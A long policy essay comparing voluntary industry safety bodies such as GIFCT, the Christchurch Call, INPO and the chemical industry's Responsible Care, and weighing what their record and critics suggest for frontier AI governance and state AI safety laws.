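In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use the nuclear power and aviation industries to defend voluntary safety bodies for AI. They argue that such bodies can apply companies' expertise and resources to emerging risks without burdening the companies too heavily. They draw four lessons from each industry, and from these derive five recommendations for consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum and two for national regulators, so they expect governments to play a part as well. Critics of self-regulation prefer to cite the chemical industry's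 voluntary code, which is a less encouraging precedent.

### Where AI differs

INPO was founded after a reactor accident in 1979 and the Call after a livestreamed attack in 2019, so companies in both industries already knew the danger was real. Frontier AI has had no comparable event to bring its companies together. Supporters can reply that the hash database was already running before Christchurch. Fear of AI has also led to some government action without a disaster. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), worries about cyberattacks pushed the Trump administration into improvised regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

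Supporters can also reply by pointing to aviation, where airlines once learned mainly from crashes. As Gizmodo recounts, the industry installed alarms for pilots who forgot to lower the landing gear only after such mistakes had caused accidents. Now the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, run jointly by the US aviation regulator and the industry, uses pooled data to look for dangers in advance. In early 2023, six cases of something being on a runway when it should not have been were enough to start a wide search for causes, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Safety Incidents Trigger Broad Search Of Possible Factors*. An AI body could study near misses in the same way, but it would have a harder job without the decades of crash investigations that have taught aviation experts which near misses to worry about.

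Competition is a more serious problem. American electricity companies mostly had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by helping each other run safer plants. Safety also saved them money, since plants that avoid emergency shutdowns sell more power. Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple shutdown at about $10 million. Thomas argues that an AI company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its computing power. RAND researchers also doubt that voluntary security commitments are adequate under competitive pressure.

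Supporters answer that a small group of rivals can watch one another closely. Thomas expects an AI regulatory body to have perhaps a dozen members, and by April 2026 every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. A catastrophe at one company could also lead to strict rules or public hostility for all of them, much as in nuclear power. Axios reported in July 2026 that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded body for this testing. Under Google's plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release.

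But INPO itself is now struggling to recruit companies that resemble AI developers more than old utilities. Of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors, Camacho found only one in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Many of the new firms come from Silicon Valley and have never run a reactor. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told him that they are trying to make money and will question anything that doesn't directly add to their profits. Oklo, which is backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to join, while an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit. All of these companies would suffer if another firm had an accident, but that has not been enough to make most of them join. This is the best reason to doubt that shared risk will keep AI companies working together. Thomas himself concludes that the Frontier Model Forum needs compulsory membership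 and a government supervisor.

AI companies would also have to share something other than file fingerprints. A platform can check an upload against the fingerprint, or hash, of a known video, but a dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking, may appear in two models that have nothing else in common. Ardern's defenders can fairly say that she was recommending a way of working together, not a particular tool. INPO sends people to judge how well a nuclear plant operates, which is closer to testing an AI model than hash matching is.

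But inspectors need to know what to look for. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) defends comparisons with aviation and clinical research but points out that AI capabilities change quickly, so what an audit before release must assess keeps changing. People also disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. Nuclear power has a milder version of this problem. INPO developed its methods around large conventional reactors, and Place acknowledges that the new designs differ.

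Some damage from AI might be impossible to undo. A platform that misses a copy of a terrorist video can still delete it the next day, but a company that publishes a dangerous model's weights cannot take back the copies people have downloaded. Thomas thinks the possibility of irreversible harm requires checks before release, and that voluntary action is not enough. Supporters can point out that a reactor meltdown is also hard to undo, and that INPO has persuaded companies to keep plants shut until they were safe. The Seoul signatories have also promised not to deploy a model in extreme cases.

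INPO had much more leverage when it asked a company to wait, because the company also faced an insurer who would read the report and a regulator with power over its licence. The Trump administration, by contrast, has publicly resisted anything resembling "an FDA for AI", according to Axios. Researchers who borrow from nuclear power often study the regulator itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a systematic review, describes work on the NRC's structure and powers, liability law and incident reporting as possible blueprints for AI. When a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman said it would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

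Law alone was not enough in nuclear power either. Three Mile Island had a regulator and insurance in 1979, and Thomas notes that neither prevented the accident. INPO's record is therefore a good argument for adding an industry body to existing regulation, but a much weaker one for relying on an industry body where there is little regulation.

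## The case that such coalitions hold power without accountability

Civil liberties groups argue that GIFCT has a good deal of power over people who never joined it, such as a Syrian who posts a video of an air strike, and that those people cannot hold it to account. Other critics have a different complaint, that a voluntary body is too weak to control its members.

In February 2020, 18 organisations, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), wrote to Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter to explain why they would not apply for seats on GIFCT's new Independent Advisory Committee. They expected to be "window-dressing" there. In July, 16 organisations, most of which had signed the first letter, wrote to Nicholas Rasmussen, a former US government official who had become GIFCT's executive director. The Center for Democracy & Technology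 published the two letters together (CDT 2020).

The best-known name for this critique is "content cartels", the legal scholar evelyn douek's term for platforms that work together to remove material or people without adequate oversight. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (douek, 2020) doesn't oppose all such cooperation, because extremists expelled from one platform often move to a smaller one that can't afford to build its own detection tools. She finds sharing easiest to defend for material that is illegal and fairly easy to define, such as images of child sexual abuse. She would probably also accept it for footage like the Christchurch video, if companies could keep the practice from extending to less extreme material. Sharing is harder to defend for terrorist content in general, because journalists, academics and a terrorist group's opponents may have good reasons to post its propaganda.

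### How one company's mistake spreads

A shared list can contain errors even when nearly everyone agrees on what belongs on it. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that keeps a database of child abuse images, mistakenly added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions. Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in Britain could no longer edit Wikipedia.

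The hash database could spread one company's error about terrorist content to others. If a company mistakes a news clip for propaganda and adds its hash, other companies' software will flag the clip too. Douek argues that those companies are then much more likely to remove it than if each had judged it independently.

Companies do make such mistakes. *Caught in the Net* (2019), by Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, gives examples involving Chechen independence, Kurdish activism and satire. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (September 2020) cites Facebook's figures for the first three months of that year, when the company removed 6.3 million pieces of "terrorist propaganda". Users appealed 180,100 of these removals, and Facebook restored 22,900 of the appealed items, about one in eight. It restored another 199,200 without an appeal. These figures cover all of Facebook's detection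 methods, so they don't show how many errors came from shared hashes.

GIFCT replies that a match does not trigger automatic removal and that GIFCT does not dictate how members use the hashes. This largely meets the objection for a company with enough reviewers, because a reviewer can watch the news clip and leave it up. But even the largest companies do not always have enough reviewers. The Star's *‘Lost memories’* (2020) reports that YouTube, Facebook and Twitter warned of mistaken removals in March 2020, when the pandemic emptied their offices and they relied more on automation.

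The reply that each company makes its own decisions is much weaker for small companies. The February signatories already knew this reply, but they expected small companies to remove matches automatically because they lacked the resources to review them. For example, Mariusz Żurawek ran the text-sharing site JustPaste.it alone from Poland. Islamic State supporters had started using it, and he struggled to moderate posts in Arabic. He could have removed all Arabic material, so GIFCT's database probably protected a lot of innocent speech on his site.

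Using the database also made JustPaste.it's owner dependent on other companies' judgement. Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* quotes an account of the site's experience in which the database allows companies to consult "verified terrorist content". Yet no outside body verifies what members add, and a site owner who believes the content has been verified is unlikely to check each match himself. The Project had no reason to help the civil liberties case, since it criticises GIFCT for doing too little against extremists.

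### What governments can get by asking

A democratic government usually can't order a company to remove lawful speech, and if it tries, the company or the user can go to court. But an official can point out that a post breaks the platform's own rules, which often forbid more than the law does. If the company agrees, it may remove the post worldwide. No judge sees the request, and the user can complain only to the company.

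The February signatories thought governments would "almost certainly" use their influence in GIFCT to get speech removed in this way. Access Now (2019), a digital rights group, had raised the same objection to the Christchurch Call the day it launched. It argued that governments should never outsource regulating speech to private companies, because citizens then lose due process and can't hold the government responsible.

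GIFCT's history gives some support to this argument. Companies hesitated over a shared terrorism database in 2016, and one technology officer predicted that governments "would all come knocking" once they heard about it. European Union legislators, who wanted action after attacks in Paris and Brussels, threatened to pass laws unless companies adopted "voluntary" measures. The companies announced the database before the end of the year. Douek concludes that the threats led directly to GIFCT.

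Officials can also be careless about what they ask companies to remove. In April 2019 France's internet referral unit, a law-enforcement team that flags material for removal, sent the Internet Archive a list of more than 500 URLs that it said were terrorist propaganda. The list included a page of out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings and a page of broadcasts from C-SPAN, the American public affairs channel.

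Some governments call their critics terrorists. Access Now pointed out that Jordan had prosecuted journalists under its terrorism laws for critical reporting. Four months later, Jordan's leader co-chaired a meeting of the Call at the United Nations. EFF, which attended, was also troubled that Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke there, because it largely blamed his rhetoric for a rise in attacks on Muslims.

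GIFCT's main reply is that governments have no access to the database. This addresses the concern that officials could add hashes or search for a particular video. But an official could still persuade a member company to remove a video under its own rules, and the company might then add the hash for other members to use.

GIFCT also points out that civil society groups held a majority on its advisory committee. That is an improvement on 2020, when the boycott left the committee almost entirely to officials and academics. But the committee's human rights condition for governments did not exclude France, whose referral unit had sent the notice to the Internet Archive. Advisers also could not have stopped an official from privately making a request to a company.

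On surveillance, the February signatories asked whether any law could force GIFCT to disclose user data. GIFCT says that members share no user data through the database. This is a good answer for hashes of images and videos, but it may become less complete as companies share more than hashes. GIFCT already allows members to share web addresses, and the Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) reports that the wider industry is moving quickly towards sharing signals that can include usernames.

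The Global Network Initiative's history helps explain why critics put little trust in advisory seats and audits. Companies helped create it in 2008, after Yahoo! and Google had been involved in human rights violations in China. It checks whether its members respect privacy and free expression. EFF, a founding member, resigned after Edward Snowden's leaks showed that those checks had failed to reveal how much user data many members were sharing with the US government.

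Still, neither letter includes an example of a government using GIFCT itself to obtain a removal it could not lawfully order. Douek also thinks cooperation could help companies resist pressure, because a small platform could answer an official's request by pointing to an established shared process. She adds that this is hard to evaluate because officials often apply pressure in private. That secrecy also makes it hard to judge the strength of the critics' argument.

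### Rules from the largest companies

GIFCT's founders dominate its board, and large platforms have the most staff to find terrorist material. When one of them decides that a video glorifies terrorism, a category Douek calls notoriously vague, its decision can affect moderation on much smaller services. Small members are free to ignore the database or check each match, but Douek thinks most lack the time and money to check, so in practice they must either accept the matches unchecked or not use the database. JustPaste.it needed about a month before it could begin removing content with the database's help, but the Counter Extremism Project did not consider that a heavy burden.

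The founders' choices also affected whose material went into the database. At first they limited it to groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list. The February signatories saw no sign that GIFCT looked beyond Islamist groups, although a white supremacist's attack on Muslims had raised GIFCT's profile. GIFCT acknowledges an "Islamist extremist-bias" in counter-terrorism as a whole and has since widened its taxonomy, partly to address that bias. The change partly answers the charge of discrimination, but companies still decide what the taxonomy covers.

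People who use the platforms have even less say. Suppose a historian uploads a clip for a lecture, and a platform removes it because it matches a hash that another company added. GIFCT requires its members to be able to handle appeals, so she should at least be able to contest the removal. This requirement especially helps users of small platforms that might otherwise offer no appeal.

It only partly meets the critics' point, because the historian can appeal only to the platform that removed her clip. If she wins, the hash may stay in the database, and another platform can remove the same clip the next day. Only members can use the database's feedback mechanism to object to an entry. GIFCT's code of ethics for its technical tools includes an appeals process, but it is for organisations that GIFCT finds in breach of the code (GIFCT, 2022). The historian may not even learn that a shared hash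 was involved. The Global Network Initiative warns that users of such highly automated systems may receive no explanation.

Douek proposes that "if there is centralized censorship, there should be centralized remediation." A successful appeal on one platform would go back to the shared database, so the historian would not have to appeal the same decision on other platforms. This could give people on small platforms a better appeals process than those platforms could afford alone.

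### Lost evidence of war crimes

People who commit war crimes often film the best evidence of them. The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, in 2017 and 2018. According to Human Rights Watch, the court relied largely on seven videos of killings posted on social media, some by his own unit. Investigators had been following the events as they happened and saved the videos. They usually arrive years later, when a platform may have removed such footage for breaking its rules on violence or extremism.

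The Syrian Archive, a project that collects and verifies footage of human rights abuses, has tried to measure the loss. By June 2020 it had saved about 1.75 million YouTube videos, of which 361,061, or 21%, were no longer online. Its sister project for Yemen found that almost 14% of its saved YouTube videos were also offline. Some users probably deleted their own videos or made them private, so these figures overstate what YouTube removed.

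Restored videos are better evidence that the platform made mistakes. The news agency AFP reported in 2021, in a story published by Rudaw, that the Syrian Archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos that YouTube had removed since 2017. The system that companies built to fight Islamic State's propaganda also led YouTube to delete the account of Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently, activists who documented Islamic State's abuses. YouTube restored the account with the archive's help.

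A case from Yemen shows how this can affect an investigator. Nick Waters, of the investigative group Bellingcat, was studying a June 2015 air strike that Amnesty International concluded had killed at least 55 civilians. In July 2019 he found a high-definition YouTube video that showed the bomb falling, children it had killed and enough of the landscape to establish the location. The video had been online for several years, but after Waters sent the link to a colleague, the video was gone by the next day. YouTube would not explain why, and Waters wondered whether their viewing had triggered an algorithm. He could not get a copy from YouTube, but in 2020 he learned that the Yemeni Archive had saved one.

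Neither this case nor the archives' totals can be traced to GIFCT's database, and YouTube has its own systems for finding extremist material. But shared hashes could make such losses worse. When Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, went back to his evidence on the shooting down of Flight MH17 over Ukraine, much of it had disappeared from the original pages, and his team had to search for copies elsewhere. There would have been fewer copies if platforms had all removed the same files.

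To protect privacy, GIFCT's database holds only hashes, so courts can't use it to recover evidence that it helped companies remove. Human Rights Watch accepts that companies should quickly remove material that incites violence, but wants an independent organisation to preserve potential evidence. American law already requires something similar for child abuse images. Companies must keep the material for a fixed period and send a copy to a national centre, which alerts the police.

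Few of these critics want platforms to do nothing. Access Now thought the Call more measured than Australian laws and proposed European ones. A participant in the Global Network Initiative's discussion said that refusing to use shared hashes probably posed greater human rights risks than using them, particularly for children. The February signatories asked for an independent human rights assessment, an outside audit of what the hashes represent, and more public information. GIFCT met the first request by commissioning and publishing BSR's *Human Rights Assessment* (2021).

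### What the critique predicts for AI

Frontier AI companies now exchange information that could affect their users. The Frontier Model Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its director told Congress in June (Meserole (2026)). The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which they share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, this may include information about "potential threat actors". If that means details of suspected users, the Forum could not reply, as GIFCT has, that its members share no user data. Frontier Model Forum (2026) also says that companies' voluntary exchanges with governments may be "informal, ongoing, and shaped by mutual agreement", which resembles what the 2020 signatories feared.

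A use that a developer considers dangerous can also threaten its business. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic called for coordinated action by the industry and governments because the copied models were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. That is a reasonable safety concern, but action against these rivals would also protect Anthropic's business. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists this practice as a type of harm alongside cyberattacks and biological misuse, and says the company shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

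Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, but the new body would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027. Li Jia (李佳), summarising that report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, writes that the body would certify auditors and set the criteria for which models need assessment. Some people in the industry fear it will keep out competitors, especially open-source developers. The White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it took further action.

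If the critics are right about such coalitions, these AI bodies would probably develop similar faults. If one company wrongly banned a security researcher, other companies would refuse her too, and winning an appeal at the first would not restore her access to the rest. Officials could get accounts closed or models withheld by asking, even where they have no power to order it. The entry terms would be easy for the founders to meet but expensive for newcomers and open-source developers, who had little part in writing them.

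The critics would be wrong, at least about AI, if these bodies corrected mistakes across all their members and adopted standards that burdened their founders as much as their founders' rivals. The critics' prediction about governments is harder to test, because a lack of known cases would count against it only if companies published the requests they received from officials.

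## The case that pledges need law behind them

A company that signs the Christchurch Call and then ignores it faces no penalty. Wolbers reports that critics say the large platforms can disregard their commitments without answering to users, shareholders or regulators. In contrast to the civil liberties groups, these critics think a voluntary coalition has too little power over its members. They think a company will keep a promise that costs it money only if the law requires it to.

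### Why a careless company gains most by joining

Suppose ten companies sign a safety pledge that costs each company $5 million a year to keep. Each company that keeps it increases public trust in the industry, and that increase is worth $1 million a year to each of the ten. All ten benefit equally because outsiders can't tell which companies are keeping the pledge. The table shows what one company gains or loses each year, in millions of dollars.

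| | The other nine keep the pledge | The other nine ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the pledge | 10 − 5 = 5 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| It ignores the pledge | 9 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, the company is $4 million better off ignoring the pledge, because it saves $5 million and loses only $1 million in reputation. If all ten companies reason this way, each ends up with nothing instead of the $5 million it could have had.

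The first column also shows that a company gains more by signing if it doesn't intend to keep its word. A company that means to comply gains $5 million by joining nine reliable members, while one that means to do nothing gains $9 million. The real gap may be wider, since a careful company often has a good reputation already and so has less to gain. Economists call these problems adverse selection, when poor performers join to hide among better ones; moral hazard, when members sign and then shirk; and free riding on other companies' efforts. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses all three.

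In this example, a penalty deters ignoring the pledge only if the expected penalty is more than $4 million. If a cheat has a one in five chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $20 million.

Companies also have more reason to keep a pledge when fewer of them share the benefit. If only two companies shared the $10 million in trust that each one's effort creates, each would get back the $5 million it spent. Frontier AI has few developers, so they may have more reason to keep a pledge than chemical manufacturers did. But a company that skips safety work can release its model sooner, which makes keeping the pledge more expensive.

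### Responsible Care

The chemical industry provides the main evidence for this argument. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

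The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. It required companies to keep reducing waste, but not by any set amount, so a company could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently broke the code, but it had never done so when two business scholars, Andrew King and Michael Lenox, studied the scheme.

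King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies and came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories must report their emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted thousands of times more than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

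Companies in Responsible Care were larger and better known than those outside it, and they polluted more for their size and type of business. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made them clean up faster, and in their main analysis members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but progress sped up after 1990 only among companies outside the scheme.

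The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the members' slower progress was no longer statistically significant. That method relied only on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left, although the theory suggests both might happen.

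King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law required factories to report their emissions. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's institute, which had the backing of a federal regulator, and suggested that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders".

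*Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care, and the industry eventually tightened the scheme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with directly helping to improve the scheme. He concluded that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and usually on impartial checks. A weak voluntary scheme can therefore improve, though this one did so after outsiders published evidence against it.

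The Seoul commitments have some of the same weaknesses. Each AI company sets its own thresholds, much as each chemical company set its own targets, and nobody can fine a company for ignoring them. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, welcomed the commitments but told Computer Weekly (*AI Seoul Summit*) that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The magazine also asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

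In Just Security's *On Christchurch Call anniversary, a step closer to eradicating terrorism online*, press freedom advocate Courtney Radsch wrote that GIFCT was still exploring what "meaningful transparency" meant in practice, with help from a working group on which she served unpaid. It is hard to hold companies to a promise of regular reporting before anyone has settled what the reports should contain, though Radsch's remark was not a demand for legislation.

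### Laws on terrorist content

In April 2019, three weeks after the Christchurch attack and before the Call existed, Australia's parliament made it a crime for online services to fail to remove "abhorrent violent material" expeditiously. The Online Safety Act 2021 gave wider powers to a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The commissioner can order services to remove the most serious material, normally within 24 hours, and can require companies to explain what they are doing about terrorist content.

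Companies do not always obey these demands, but the law can still get answers from them, if slowly. According to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*, Telegram received one in March 2024 and provided the information five months after the deadline. The regulator issued a penalty of A$957,780 in February 2025. Telegram did not pay and went to court, arguing among other things that it was not the "provider" of the Telegram service, but dropped the case that November.

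The European Union's regulation on terrorist content online has applied since June 2022. An authority in any member state can send a hosting company a removal order, and the company has one hour to take the material down or block access to it throughout the EU. Member states can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if it persistently fails to comply.

The EU regulation also addresses some of the complaints that civil liberties groups made about GIFCT. It exempts material published for journalism, education, art or research. Companies must normally keep what they remove for six months, in case a user appeals or an investigator needs it. Both the company and the user can challenge a removal order in court. But a company can still remove exempt material under its own rules, and six months is too short for war crimes investigators who arrive years later.

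The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers all illegal content, turned several of the Call's promises into legal duties. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most other online services since February 2024. Platforms must tell users why they removed a post and let them contest the decision. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks from their services and algorithms every year and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. For a large platform, such a fine could easily exceed the savings from ignoring its duties.

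Britain is moving towards making hash matching a legal requirement. On 16 November 2026 the government put new codes of practice before Parliament. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026) that platforms "will also have to" use hash matching against terrorist material. Parliament had 40 days to object, so the requirement was not yet in force in early December.

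"Have to" is also a little too strong. According to a UK government memorandum on an earlier set of measures, the steps in these codes are not mandatory in themselves. A company that follows the code counts as having complied with its legal duties, but it can use another method if it can show that the method works equally well.

Britain has already adopted something like GIFCT's incident protocol. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on crisis response recommends that companies prepare for sudden surges of illegal or harmful content, and that some of them set up a dedicated channel for the police. The measures came into force on 2 November 2026. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* notes that a company doesn't have to publish its protocol, so outsiders may learn less about it than about GIFCT's.

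A regulator also keeps its authority over a company that leaves a voluntary body. X left GIFCT in 2025, but in October 2026 it submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terrorist content, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

### State laws on frontier AI

American states have turned the central Seoul promise into a legal duty. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

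New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Both laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

These laws make it riskier for a company to ignore its published framework, but they don't define how much risk from a model is too much. SB 53 also omits the Seoul promise to withhold a model in extreme cases, so that promise binds a company only if the company includes it in its own framework. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. A company might worry more about a public lawsuit for breaking its own safety rules than about the fine.

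Someone also has to check whether a company is following its framework. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). In the payoff example, audits would raise the chance of catching a company that cheats, so a smaller fine could deter cheating.

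### Did pledges lead to law or delay it?

On the more favourable reading, voluntary schemes gave legislators something to build on. Hash matching had been in use for years before Britain moved to require it, so lawmakers knew it was possible and roughly what it could do. The same may be true of safety frameworks. The California legislature found in SB 53 that major developers had already made publishing them an industry best practice, but that not all were reporting consistently enough. Legislators would have found it harder to require published frameworks in 2022, when hardly anyone knew what one should contain.

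On the less favourable reading, pledges gave governments a reason to wait. *The platform governance triangle* (2019) describes how various groups proposed voluntary commitments as a better alternative to legislation when laws in Germany, Singapore and Australia raised concerns about free expression. The threat of European legislation produced the shared database in 2016, but Britain did not move to require hash matching for terrorist content until almost ten years later.

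The European Commission proposed its terrorist content regulation in September 2018, six months before the Christchurch attacks, and the regulation still became law after the Call. These dates don't support a simple account in which the Call delayed legislation, at least in Europe. The Commission had first tried voluntary cooperation through the EU Internet Forum, but it explained in its proposal that not all the affected companies had taken part and that progress across the industry was too slow. That voluntary phase may have delayed European legislation by two or three years, but it also showed legislators which companies would not take part.

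For AI, the evidence of delay is mixed. The White House commitments of 2023 were supposed to last until regulation replaced them, but Congress has still not passed an equivalent law. In California, SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53, would have required annual independent audits from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so the first audits under a state law will come two years later, in Illinois. But Newsom's main objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings. Voluntary pledges may have made the veto easier to defend, but there is little evidence that they caused it.

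Each reading can be true in different places. Pledges seem to have helped most where legislators were already prepared to act, as in the EU. They seem to have remained the main safeguard longest where legislators could not agree, as in the US Congress.

### What law cannot easily do

Much extremist material is legal, particularly in the United States. Brian Fishman, who worked on counterterrorism at Meta, argues in a paper for Brookings that platforms already restrict terrorists and hate groups far more than the American government could under the First Amendment. He fears that a law aimed at illegal content would distract companies from groups that are dangerous but not banned, such as the Ku Klux Klan. It could also lead them to remove too much content from ordinary users, such as supporters of Palestinian nationalism, who share a political cause with a banned group.

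Fishman still wants regulation, but of a different kind. He would first require platforms to disclose in detail how they protect their services from abuse, with heavier duties for services that have more places where users can post. This approach resembles SB 53's and leaves companies free to do more than the law requires.

The Dangerous Speech Project's *Response to the Christchurch Call* also prefers the voluntary Call to laws that try to force companies to remove all harmful content, because neither people nor software can find it all quickly and accurately. This is a good objection to such laws, but it applies much less to the EU's one-hour rule, because an official has already found the material and told the company where it is.

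National borders also limit what the law can do. After a 16-year-old stabbed a bishop in a Sydney church in April 2024, Australia's regulator ordered X to remove footage of the attack. X hid the posts from users in Australia but refused to delete them worldwide. A federal court declined to extend a temporary order against the company, and the regulator dropped the case. A voluntary agreement could in principle have covered every country, but only if X had been willing to keep it.

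Small companies may avoid a law by leaving the country. Baker (2026), of Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, expects Britain's hash-matching measure to cover many small file-sharing services. He predicts that many will have to comply, block British users or ignore the fines, as he says the message board 4chan has done. If he is right, the requirement will work best on larger companies with business in Britain, many of which already use hash matching.

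Law is also slow, which matters more for AI. Ofcom's *Pushing platforms to go further* (June 2025) proposed new measures against terrorist content, but the government took 17 months to put the resulting codes before Parliament. The Online Safety Act 2023 also allows Ofcom to order a company to use particular technology to detect terrorist content. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices*, Ofcom still could not use that power in February 2026, because ministers had not approved the accuracy standards it depends on. AI developers can release several generations of models during delays this long.

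SB 53 partly avoids this problem by leaving the technical detail to the companies. A developer can update its safety framework when its models change, without waiting for the legislature, and a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year. But a developer can also weaken its framework. It has to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. A developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold can therefore raise the threshold first and still comply with the law.

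## Did companies do what they pledged?

Critics of voluntary pledges predict that companies will keep promises that demand little or that outsiders can easily see, and neglect those that are demanding and hidden. Much of the best evidence on terrorist content comes from officials who could compel companies to answer questions, while the best evidence on AI comes mostly from researchers who scored what the companies had chosen to publish.

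### The Buffalo shooting

On 14 May 2022 a white supremacist killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and broadcast the attack on Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming site. Amazon had signed the Call three years earlier, promising immediate and effective measures against this kind of broadcast.

The Buffalo gunman streamed the shooting on Twitch for about two minutes, according to Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* (2022). The Christchurch gunman had streamed on Facebook for 17 minutes, so Twitch did much better. But two minutes was long enough for somebody to record the stream, and Twitch could do nothing about copies on other sites.

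GIFCT issued an alert about two hours after the shooting, as Paresh Dave reported in WIRED in September 2024, and its members hashed some 870 items over the next 26 hours. They followed an established procedure for attacks in progress, which they had lacked in 2019. Two hours is still a long time, given how fast copies of the Christchurch video had spread.

The figure of 870 is a poor measure of how well the companies did, because it counts the items they hashed, not the copies people tried to upload. Facebook's figures for Christchurch were more useful. They showed that, of the copies it removed in the first day, its software had blocked about 80% at upload.

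New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published a report in October 2022 on the role of online platforms in the attack. Her office used thousands of pages of subpoenaed company documents, according to BuzzFeed News. BET reported that her investigators found graphic content and the gunman's manifesto on sites including Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, TikTok and Rumble. Facebook and Twitter had both signed the Call and helped found GIFCT, and Facebook's parent company owned Instagram.

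Companies fell short of the Call's very strict standard, which requires them to remove such material immediately and permanently. A few surviving copies could still be a good result if thousands of people had tried to upload the video, and finding a copy doesn't show how long it had been online.

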